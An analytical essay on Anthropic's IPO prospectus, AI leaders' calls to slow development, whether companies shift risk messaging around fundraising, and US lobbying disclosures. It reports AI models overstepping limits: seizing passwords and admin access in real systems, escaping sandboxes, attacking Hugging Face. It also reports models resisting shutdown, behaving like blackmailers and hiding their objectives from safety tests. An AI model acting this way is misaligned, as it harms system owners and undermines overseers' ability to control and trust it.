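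The most quoted warning is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic described this as a concern held by people including some "within our organization", not as its official view. That is weaker than Hubinger's "we really do earnestly believe". The people who are worried include the head of alignment research and the chief executive, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. An investor who read only the prospectus might think the concern was limited to a few employees.

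Other warnings are much more specific. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of the company's models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them found a password and used it to become an administrator. It then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

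That reassurance is limited. In its own public assessment of the incidents in September, Anthropic had judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Both statements can be true, since a model can hack a system and harm its owner while sticking to its assigned goal.

Anthropic also said that its models write a growing share of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. It warned that misaligned models "could undermine that work" or introduce weaknesses into the next generation. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), a hostile commentary with long extracts, quotes a related warning that flaws could compound from one version of Claude to the next and be hard to detect.

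Detecting such flaws is also becoming harder. According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Models could also do more work on their own than human reviewers can check. These may be the most important admissions in the document for holding the company to its word, because a promise to test every model is worth less if the tests are becoming less reliable. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would face the same difficulty.

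Anthropic acknowledged that commercial pressure could make the danger worse. It said its success depends largely on having the best models, and their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as quoted by Mills. It also warned that a catastrophic incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, or possibly even the whole insurance industry, could cover.

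### AI that speeds up AI research

The business plan in the prospectus depends on AI systems building better AI systems, which Amodei's essay treats as a reason to slow down. Mowshowitz concluded that this process, "closing the loop", is Anthropic's core plan. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Carpenter, whose outlook is very different, also got the impression that investors were meant to see rapid self-improvement as essential.

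On November 2, Anthropic added a stronger warning in the first amendment to its prospectus. Under the company's published safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, extra safety rules apply once it reaches a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), internal estimates suggested that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors learned this 16 days before the company priced its shares.

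Anthropic also admits in the prospectus that it might notice a major acceleration in its own progress only "after it has occurred", and so have no chance to prepare. This weakens the protection that the threshold offers, because the safety rule tied to it is useful only if someone is measuring the rate of progress.

Amodei told the public in his essay that recursive self-improvement might not be worth pursuing at all, while Anthropic, as Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, told investors that its business needs it. A company can hold both views if it thinks that everyone should hold back but that doing so alone would ruin it. But the essay's words "if at all" leave open the possibility that Anthropic will not do this work, and an investor who accepted the business plan would expect the shares to do badly in that case.

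### Politics and the appeal of safety

Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash", among other things, which it had already faced. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labeled the company a "supply-chain risk".

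Anthropic challenged the label in court. In August, a federal district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Nolan, the company told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

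Anthropic also accommodated the government on smaller matters. On September 29 the president ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order did not apply to private companies, but 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*, compared the November 2 and November 10 versions of the prospectus and found that Anthropic had adopted the new term in much of the text. According to a note in the new version, the terms were interchangeable, so the change did not affect the warnings. The company had also reordered its risk factors.

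The prospectus presents safety as a selling point as well as a cost. On the cover, Anthropic described its legal form as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". Later, it wrote of helping to bring humanity "safely into an era where transformative AI exerts tremendous" influence, a passage quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story republished by ABC News. Experts told the Associated Press that the company had left itself wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society, which would make it hard for any investor to prove that it had failed to do so.

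### The essay and the prospectus side by side

The two texts agree closely about what Anthropic will do alone, and differ most in how they describe the danger and the cost of avoiding it:

| | Amodei's essay | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is catastrophe? | In 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents could be able to take over the internet | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", a concern held by some inside the company |
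| Who should slow down? | All frontier developers, with help from governments | The whole industry, since slowing down alone would not work (Mowshowitz's reading) |
| What will Anthropic do alone? | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | The same |
| What does safety cost it? | Little commercial advantage, if others slow down too | Possibly slower progress than competitors and slower revenue growth, plus a training delay of more than a month |

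Amodei's essay is more alarming than the prospectus about the likelihood of catastrophe because it includes a date and a mechanism. It describes a botnet that could appear within a year, so readers can check in September 2027 whether the worry was justified. The existential warning in the prospectus has no date, and a company could repeat it unchanged for decades. Neither text is strictly a forecast, since Amodei wrote only that agents "could be capable" of such an attack.

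Both the essay and the prospectus put the duty to slow down on the industry as a whole. Mowshowitz presented this as a new finding from the prospectus, writing that pacing is "not something they will do on their own". But Amodei had already told the public in September that the second step "requires industry-wide coordination". The essay did not promise that Anthropic would slow down by itself, although its title, "We Must Pace the Frontier", could easily suggest otherwise.

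Anthropic gave investors the same commitment to admit evaluators that it had given the public six weeks earlier. In those six weeks, it could have dropped the commitment or made it conditional on what rivals did. The consistency matters because this commitment is the easiest of these statements to check. In late November, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators had begun work.

Surprisingly, the prospectus is more concrete than the essay about the commercial downsides of safety work. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defenses against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) also reported the company's warning that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and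 affect its revenue growth. The essay, by contrast, promised that coordinated pacing would let companies do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The delay is good evidence that Anthropic has accepted some loss for safety. It is weaker evidence that the company would act against its own interests, because the weights are also its most valuable property, and a firm that didn't care about safety would still want to protect them from theft. The month's delay is also much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that "the real test" comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

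### Candor, marketing or legal caution?

Mills called the prospectus "an unusually candid warning", and the details about hacked systems and unreliable safety tests support that. A company that wanted only to reassure investors would be unlikely to volunteer that its models are learning to hide their objectives. However, Anthropic had already disclosed the four hacking incidents to the public between July 30 and September 9, so leaving them out in October would have been pointless and legally dangerous. The November 2 warning about accelerating progress is better evidence of candor, because Anthropic used it to give investors an internal estimate about the near future.

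Mowshowitz reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that Anthropic played down the danger, and he objected that it treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. The extracts in Carpenter partly support him. In a sentence about errors that nobody may be able to detect or repair, Anthropic warned that flaws could compound across generations of models, but strangely named the consequence as damage to "our ability to deploy the most advanced, capable, and useful AI models".

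But other passages do not fit Mowshowitz's description, because they warn of things that ordinary software companies don't have to warn about. Anthropic wrote of "self-preserving" behavior and of systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had shown behavior resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. He also thought that Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety, but its warning about slower revenue growth is evidence against that.

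Some of the gravest warnings also appear later in the prospectus, outside the risk factors. Anthropic wrote there that AI could concentrate wealth and power, "destabilize the geopolitical order" and cause large-scale harm that its users cannot see. This also weakens Chakravorti's complaint that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors, although a few sentences in a document of about 400 pages are easy to miss.

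Critics suspected that the September essay was salesmanship. Vonk compared Amodei to a baker who warns customers about his own bread. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was also preparing an IPO and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf was mainly concerned with power, arguing that the industry should not be allowed to police itself even if Amodei is sincere.

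A warning that AI agents could take over the internet implies that they are extremely powerful, which may attract buyers. A slowdown would also suit whichever company is ahead when it starts. The favorable replies from Altman and Musk complicate this argument, since neither had an obvious reason to protect Anthropic's lead. They may have thought a slowdown would give all the leading companies an advantage over newcomers, or they may simply have agreed.

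The existential warning is vaguer in the prospectus than in the essay or in Hubinger's post, which suggests that Anthropic did not use fear mainly as marketing. If it had, the warning would likely have been most vivid where the company was asking for money. Anthropic openly sold investors on its care in handling a dangerous technology. The dispute with the Pentagon also shows that a reputation for caution can lose customers, including the largest one in the country.

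Ordinary legal caution explains more of the text than any of these motives do. Fear of lawsuits over omitted risks explains most of its length and, after the *Alphabet* ruling, its detailed account of the hacking incidents. A careful lawyer would have insisted on much of what Mills read as candor.

Caution explains less well why the existential warning is so mild. A lawyer worried only about investors would have preferred a stronger warning, since shareholders can't sue a company for being too frank about its risks. The lawyers may have worried about other lawsuits as well. If an AI system hurt people, a signed statement that the company believed its products could kill everyone would help the victims' case. Or Anthropic may not have wanted to frighten buyers, as Mowshowitz suspected. The wording fits both explanations, but the correspondence with the SEC and the earlier drafts may help to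 distinguish them if they show how the passage changed.

### Anthropic's own explanation

Amodei gave his fullest account in late November, after the shares had started trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argued that the danger of building AI depends on choices, such as how carefully a company trains a model and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and said that with the right choices the risks could become "very small".

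This would be a principled reason to leave a probability out of a prospectus, since a single figure hides the assumptions behind it. But it does not fully explain the vague wording. Anthropic could have told investors in two sentences, as Amodei told the public, that its leaders consider the risk serious and believe good decisions can reduce it.

Amodei also defended the decision to build dangerous technology while warning about it. He wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. He described asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which practice had won them over. He thinks this works best for the leading company but admitted that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Critics who call safety a form of marketing therefore partly agree with Amodei that it helps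 attract staff and customers, but they disagree with him about whether the competition makes anyone safer.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The delayed training run and the refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms fit that claim. He still regarded a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". An outsider could hardly show that the company had broken this promise, because only Anthropic can tell when its beliefs have changed.

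The second essay also returned to the problem of AI that builds better AI. Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which Anthropic's draft bill later takes further. One was a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The speed limit is at least a definite proposal, and it is consistent with the prospectus because a limit that binds every company would remove the danger of losing to a faster rival.

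But such a law would restrict the work that Anthropic had just told investors its business depends on. On the first day of trading, Amodei said that Anthropic would not let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development, EconoTimes reported. Until a speed limit exists, that pledge is hard to reconcile with a plan that requires the company to close the loop before its competitors do.

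## Do AI companies change their message when they need investors?

Some critics thought Anthropic was using fear of AI to sell shares, while Mowshowitz thought it was hiding its concerns about AI from investors. Both suspicions assume that a company says something different about AI risk or regulation because it is about to raise money. This financing hypothesis is hard to prove because nobody can observe what the company would have said on the same day, after the same events, if it had not needed the money.

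### What would count as evidence

If AI companies change their message when they need investors, the change could go in either direction. A company might play down danger to reassure investors, in which case its warnings should decrease as the share sale approaches and return once it has the money. Or it might play up danger to make its technology sound powerful, and then its warnings should increase before the sale and decrease afterwards. A fair test has to name the direction in advance, because otherwise any change would count as support.

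Evidence for the hypothesis would include:

- a change that starts when the company prepares to raise money and reverses afterwards
- no such change, in the same months, at similar companies that are not raising money
- emails or drafts in which someone asks for the change because of investors

Evidence against it would include:

- the same message from the same people years earlier, when they had nothing to sell
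- the same change at companies that did not need money
- a different event, such as an accident, just before the change
- signs that the new message made it harder to raise money

### What research on earlier share sales found

A 2000 study by the accounting researchers Mark Lang and Russell Lundholm comes close to testing the hypothesis. They compared about 40 listed companies that were selling new shares with similar companies that were not. About six months before the sale, the sellers began releasing much more information, especially the kinds over which managers had the most discretion. When the companies announced the sale, share prices fell much further at those that had sharply increased their disclosure than at those that had kept it steady. Shares in the companies that had increased disclosure also did worse afterwards, which Lang and Lundholm read as a sign of hype.

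The companies selling shares did not make more forecasts, which securities law discourages before an offering. If AI companies behave similarly, any change in their message should appear where the law restricts them least, such as in essays about risk and policy. But the sample was small, and the companies in it were already publicly traded.

Kenneth Ahern and Denis Sosyura found similar timing in takeovers. A company that buys another with its own shares wants a high share price while the two sides negotiate how many shares it will hand over. Such companies generated many more news stories during those negotiations, which raised their share price only briefly.

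Douglas Cook, Robert Kieschnick and Robert Van Ness studied US IPOs from 1993 to 2000. Companies with more news coverage before listing tended to have more small investors buying their shares and larger first-day gains. This gives companies a motive to seek publicity, although an exciting company would attract reporters and buyers anyway. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald studied the prospectuses of 1,887 US IPOs from 1997 to 2010 and found that shares tended to rise more on the first day when the prospectus used more uncertain language. Since the company does not receive that first-day gain, cautious wording may cost it money.

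Researchers disagree about how much companies inflate their reported profits for an IPO. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and T. J. Wong studied 1,649 US companies that listed between 1980 and 1992, and estimated how much each had used accounting choices to raise its reported profit. Over the next three years, the quarter of companies with the most aggressive accounting returned about 20 percentage points less to shareholders than the quarter with the most conservative. Ray Ball and Lakshmanan Shivakumar disputed that method and found that British companies reported more conservatively when they went public, probably because more people were checking. Scrutiny may have a similar effect on safety statements, which would fit the specific warnings in Anthropic's prospectus.

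Few researchers have studied whether US companies lobby more as an IPO approaches. Those who study politics and IPOs have often focused on China, where the state controls much of the economy. Joseph Fan, T. J. Wong and Tianyu Zhang studied 790 newly listed Chinese companies, 27 percent of which had a chief executive who was or had been a government official. Shares in the companies with these chief executives did about 18 percent worse over three years than shares in the others. Because this finding is about who runs a company, it is almost no evidence of whether an American AI company changes its lobbying to please investors.

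None of these studies measured companies' warnings about their own technology. They make it plausible that companies manage their publicity around a share sale, but they cannot show whether Anthropic or OpenAI did.

### OpenAI's changing message

OpenAI has talked about limits on AI for years, with a noticeable change of tone in between:

| Date | Financing at the time | Message about risk or regulation |
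|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Four months after a large Microsoft investment | Companies could agree to limit how fast AI improves |
| May 2025 | A $40 billion round, partly dependent on restructuring | Requiring government approval before release would be disastrous |
| November 2025 | Restructuring completed nine days earlier | Superintelligence could be catastrophic |
| June 2026 | Confidential draft submitted to the SEC | Some things are easier as a private company |
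| September 2026 | Seeking $30 billion | The industry should slow down |
| November 30, 2026 | Seeking up to $20 billion | Companies should agree on limits to superintelligence |

In a 2023 post about governing superintelligence, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested a cap on the yearly growth of AI capabilities, but also argued that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence". OpenAI's November 2026 proposal revived an idea that two of its authors had published three and a half years earlier.

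Altman sounded very different in May 2025, when he told a Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. OpenAI had just agreed to what was then the largest private funding round in history, and its main investor, SoftBank, could cut its contribution if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. This is the best evidence for the version of the hypothesis in which companies reassure investors, because the message softened while a great deal of money was at stake.

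But federal policy had changed too, as President Trump had taken office in January and revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. In February, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI weapons, although it had no share sale pending. Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025, three months before Anthropic closed a $13 billion round. If the need for money had caused OpenAI's change, we would expect Anthropic to have moved in the same direction and Google not to have. Politics and competition with China explain Google's behavior better, and probably explain part of OpenAI's.

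OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. On November 6 it published a post warning of "potentially catastrophic" risks from superintelligence (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*). The company also wrote that the fundamental socioeconomic contract might have to change (Rediff, 2025). This timing fits the reassurance version, which predicts that warnings return just after a deal closes.

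However, OpenAI still needed investors, since it was reportedly already preparing for an IPO. That same week, its finance chief had suggested that the government should "backstop" its spending on chips and data centers, then withdrew the idea. Within days, Microsoft announced that it would build "humanist superintelligence" with safety guardrails. Microsoft did not need investors' money, but it owned about 27 percent of OpenAI and so had a financial interest in OpenAI's value.

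### "Likely easier as a private company"

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, when it raised $122 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). When it announced its confidential draft IPO filing in June, it said a listing might be some way off because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". It did not say what they were. OpenAI may have meant a costly safety pause, which public shareholders might resist, but a large acquisition or another year of heavy losses is just as plausible.

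Reports from later that month suggest a more ordinary motive for waiting. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Both reasons could be true. The remark is still useful for judging the company's later statements, because OpenAI said publicly, before the summer's incidents, that it expected a listing to restrict what it could do.

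In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. OpenAI still released its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. The August pause cost the company less in the short run than delaying a product would have, because pausing training does not reduce revenue from models already trained.

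Three days after that release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* called this an odd statement from the head of research at the company shipping fastest. At about the same time, OpenAI reported that its researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that agents now handled much of the troubleshooting, though OpenAI stressed that people still set its research priorities. Investors could read these figures as a sign of growth, though they could also help explain Pachocki's concern.

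OpenAI was talking about a slowdown before Amodei published his September essay, so it was not simply copying a competitor that was about to list. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's appeals on September 9. Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

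On September 14, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) quoted Altman's view that the shift to safety would have a cost but would be worth it to keep people confident in US companies. Two days later, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors in a new private round were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion. Companies don't usually tell investors about such a cost while negotiating a price with them, and a company that wanted only to reassure them would have kept quiet about it.

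### The proposal of November 30

OpenAI went further on November 30 with *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman, Brockman and the company. It proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future.

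They used perplexity as the measure, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. A model learns to predict text by giving a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower number is better.

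The proposal lacks the details needed to enforce it. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until those details are added, the proposal does not restrict OpenAI, and investors have no reason to lower their estimates of its future profits. OpenAI also wrote in the post that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", a statement investors would have welcomed.

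Disagreement inside OpenAI may explain some of the vagueness, because people who disagree about safeguards can more easily agree on a principle than on a specific number. In a *New York Times* interview on November 18, Altman said that he and Brockman agreed it would be a "terrible idea" to hand control to AI but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*.

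Other things OpenAI did put it at more of a competitive disadvantage. It stopped training and testing its most capable models for part of September after another escape, and said the pause had "a real competitive cost". Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting that disadvantage. The figures could also help OpenAI raise money by showing steady progress, so even publishing them doesn't prove that the company was sincere.

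OpenAI was still struggling to raise money, even after lowering its target. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* put the amount raised by early December at about $11 billion, and OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. OpenAI talked more about limits that autumn, whereas a company adjusting its message to reassure reluctant investors would be expected to talk about them less.

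The weak fundraising suggests another way financing could have influenced OpenAI's position, without the company trying to impress investors. A company that cannot raise as much as it wants will find it harder to keep up with richer competitors, and a limit on everyone would protect it from them. Altman and Brockman openly argued for shared rules so that cautious companies would not be left behind. However, OpenAI first called for a slowdown before it cut its targets, which weakens this explanation.

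### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic kept warning about the dangers of AI after it had collected its IPO money, which it had done by November 20. If it had been exaggerating danger to sell shares, its warnings should have softened. On November 30, 11 days after the shares began trading and hours before OpenAI's post, Amodei published the second essay, announcing that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He also wanted the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

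Amodei also committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. He admitted that this was much shorter than the 60 days he had previously called for, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Outsiders cannot see when a company starts using a model internally, but the evaluators working inside Anthropic could check whether it waits.

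Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a training delay of more than a month, which it attributed to the security of its model weights. This is probably the same costly delay that Anthropic announced less than two weeks after the sale, and if so, buyers knew the most important fact before they paid. If Anthropic held anything back from investors, it is more likely to have been the 14-day rule, although the company may not have settled the rule by then.

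Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's proposal on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss measures a model after its first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well, and loss doesn't measure what it learns from this. Kaplan also thought companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

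These objections make sense whoever raises them. They also matter for financing. Customers pay mostly for skills such as writing code, and a company could keep improving its product while staying under a loss limit, so such a limit would worry investors less than it might seem. OpenAI's Pachocki had, however, suggested using loss together with other measurements.

Kaplan wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight". In September, Amodei had written that they should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Kaplan's wording is easier to reconcile with a business plan that depends on AI helping to build better AI. The difference is only a few words, and the statements are by different people, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic's message changed after the listing, but it is worth watching for in the company's later statements.

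Some of the pressures on what a company says before a listing continue after it. Both November 30 and December 4 fall within the 25 days after the offering in which companies usually remain careful about what they say. Founders and employees also still own shares, which they often can't sell until months after an IPO. Securities law also gave Anthropic a reason to say less in October and early November. Kaplan noted that AI companies rarely share loss figures, so publishing them during the road show might have looked like unusual promotion. If a company speaks more freely after its IPO, it may have said less earlier to comply with the law rather than to mislead investors.

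### SpaceX and Elon Musk

Musk warned that AI could be extremely dangerous as early as 2014, long before he had an AI company to raise money for. In March 2023, the same month he registered xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of such models take safety precautions. He took this position between two xAI funding rounds, which raised $6 billion each in May and December, even though many investors disliked it.

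His company's behavior is harder to reconcile with his warnings. xAI closed a $20 billion funding round in January 2026, even though regulators in several countries began investigating its chatbot, Grok, that month for producing sexualized images of real people. If investors pay little attention to a safety scandal, a company has less reason to change its safety message for them.

SpaceX's IPO marketing to individual investors, including its "hype video", was mainly enthusiastic. In September, three months after SpaceX raised $75 billion, Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. This timing is consistent with a company promoting excitement first and discussing restraint later, but Musk had also given warnings before the IPO, which makes that explanation less convincing.

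SpaceX is a weak test of whether AI companies change their message when they need investors. Its investors were also buying into a rocket and satellite business, so a warning about Grok mattered less to its share price than a similar warning would to Anthropic's. The legally binding text is better for comparison than Musk's posts. SpaceX's confidential drafts are now public, so anyone can check whether its warnings about Grok and AI regulation changed as the share sale approached.

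### Companies with nothing to sell

The call for a slowdown in September allows a comparison across four companies, because their leaders responded to the same proposal within days:

| Leader | Company's need for money in September 2026 | Position on slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | IPO about two months away | Proposed it |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Negotiating a private round | Backed it |
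| Elon Musk, SpaceX | IPO completed in June | Backed it |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No IPO pending, and a parent company listed since 2004 | Backed it |

Hassabis's support is the most informative, since the need for an IPO cannot explain it. If four companies in such different financial positions say roughly the same thing in the same week, they are probably responding to something they share. But a successful IPO was also good for Google, which already owned part of Anthropic and SpaceX and bought more Anthropic shares when that company listed. It is also easy to endorse a slowdown that nobody has yet defined, so the four endorsements are weaker evidence than binding commitments would be.

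### Other explanations for the timing

The incidents of summer 2026 explain the September messages better than financing does. They involved the same danger that the companies warned about in September, and OpenAI's two training pauses each followed an escape. The timing of its fundraising matches the pauses much less closely. The incidents also affected every leading developer, whether or not it needed money. However, the incidents do not explain the change of tone in 2025, which came a year earlier.

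Competition probably mattered as well. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Pausing some training could free chips for paying customers, so a safety measure may also have helped the business. Employees also added pressure. According to Constantin, 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other AI companies had already issued a call in July, and OpenAI needs to keep its researchers whether or not it is selling shares.

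Elections are a less convincing explanation. A company might have wanted to look responsible to voters and candidates before the congressional elections on November 3, but OpenAI and Anthropic published their most detailed proposals on November 30. They may have had the next Congress in mind, since its members would decide whether to regulate them.

The leaders may also believe what they say. Altman, Brockman and Musk all gave similar warnings years ago, and the pauses had real costs. But sincerity does not explain the timing of their statements, and a sincere person can still choose a good moment to speak. Amodei, for example, could believe everything in his essay and also be pleased that potential investors were reading it.

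Timing alone cannot show whether AI companies change their message when they need investors, because they are almost always raising money. OpenAI announced a large funding round in October 2024, another in March 2025, a big sale of employees' shares in October 2025 and a third round in March 2026. It then submitted its draft prospectus in June and began seeking more money in September. Nearly every day since July 2024 falls within three months of one of these events, so almost any statement OpenAI made in that period would seem timed to its fundraising, whatever the real cause.

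OpenAI's draft prospectus could provide a better test. OpenAI submitted it on June 8, a month before the attack on Hugging Face and three months before the company began the private round. If OpenAI goes ahead with an IPO, it will have to publish the draft and every later amendment. Readers will then see how it described the danger of losing control of its models before both events. If the warnings became stronger soon after July, that would suggest the incidents prompted the change. If they changed only when investors hesitated in the autumn, that would be the first good evidence for the financing hypothesis.

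## How much of AI companies' lobbying can the public see?

AI companies publish essays on policy but do most of their lobbying in private. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 lets the public see who lobbied the federal government, on roughly which subjects and for how much money, but companies don't have to disclose what they asked for.

### Who has to register

The act covers "lobbying contacts", which are spoken or written communications with members of Congress, their staff or senior executive branch officials about laws, rules, contracts and other government decisions. It excludes speeches, articles and testimony to Congress, so it does not cover Altman's 2025 Senate testimony or Amodei's essays, although both men were trying to influence policy.

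A company has to register if it meets two conditions:

1. It has at least one employee who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of their working time on lobbying over three months.
2. It spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. (An outside lobbying firm has to register for a client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter.)

It then has 45 days to register and must file a report, Form LD-2, within 20 days of the end of each quarter. Breaking the rules can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and a knowing and corrupt violation can bring a prison term, but prosecutors rarely pursue either penalty.

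Because of the 20 percent test, a chief executive can meet a dozen senators in Washington without counting as a lobbyist. As a result, the reports often leave out the people officials most want to hear from.

### One report, line by line

Anthropic signed its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June on the evening of July 20, the day it was due. The company submitted its confidential draft to the SEC during the same quarter.

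| Lines | What the form is for | What Anthropic entered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | Name, address and quarter | An address in San Francisco, second quarter of 2026 |
| 12 to 14 | Money, to the nearest $10,000 | $1.97 million |
| 15 | General subject areas | Seven, including defense, energy, health and labor |
| 16 | Specific issues | Up to 25 entries per area, 14 of which name a bill |
| 17 | Which parts of government it contacted | House, Senate, White House Office, Commerce, Treasury |
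| 18 | Names of lobbyists | Seven employees |
| 19 to 29 | Foreign interests, changes to the registration, lobbyists' criminal convictions | Nothing of note |

Line 16 is the most informative. Anthropic's entries there include the Chip Security Act, the GUARD Act, the annual defense bill and an export rule on AI. But the description next to each bill is usually just "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic wanted the bill passed, blocked or changed. Another entry, "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", could cover almost any AI policy, including a federal law to override state AI laws.

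One bill on the list, the AI National Security Safeguards Act, has no number. That may mean Anthropic was discussing it before any member of Congress had introduced it. The form has no line for reporting whether the company commented on the text, supplied some of it or had nothing to do with the drafting.

Anthropic did not list the Department of War among its contacts on line 17, although it reported lobbying on "DOW Procurement, Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy", the subjects of its dispute with the department. The omission could be innocent, since Anthropic may have raised the matter only with Congress and the White House, and talks with an agency about a court case do not count as lobbying. The form also doesn't show which senators or officials a company met, or when.

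A company discloses its lobbyists' former government jobs only when it first lists them, so readers need an earlier report to understand line 18, where lobbyists are named. In its first-quarter report, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that one of its lobbyists had been the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and that another had worked for a Defense Department official and several members of Congress. The second-quarter report lists the same two people without their job histories, and does not list Amodei as a lobbyist.

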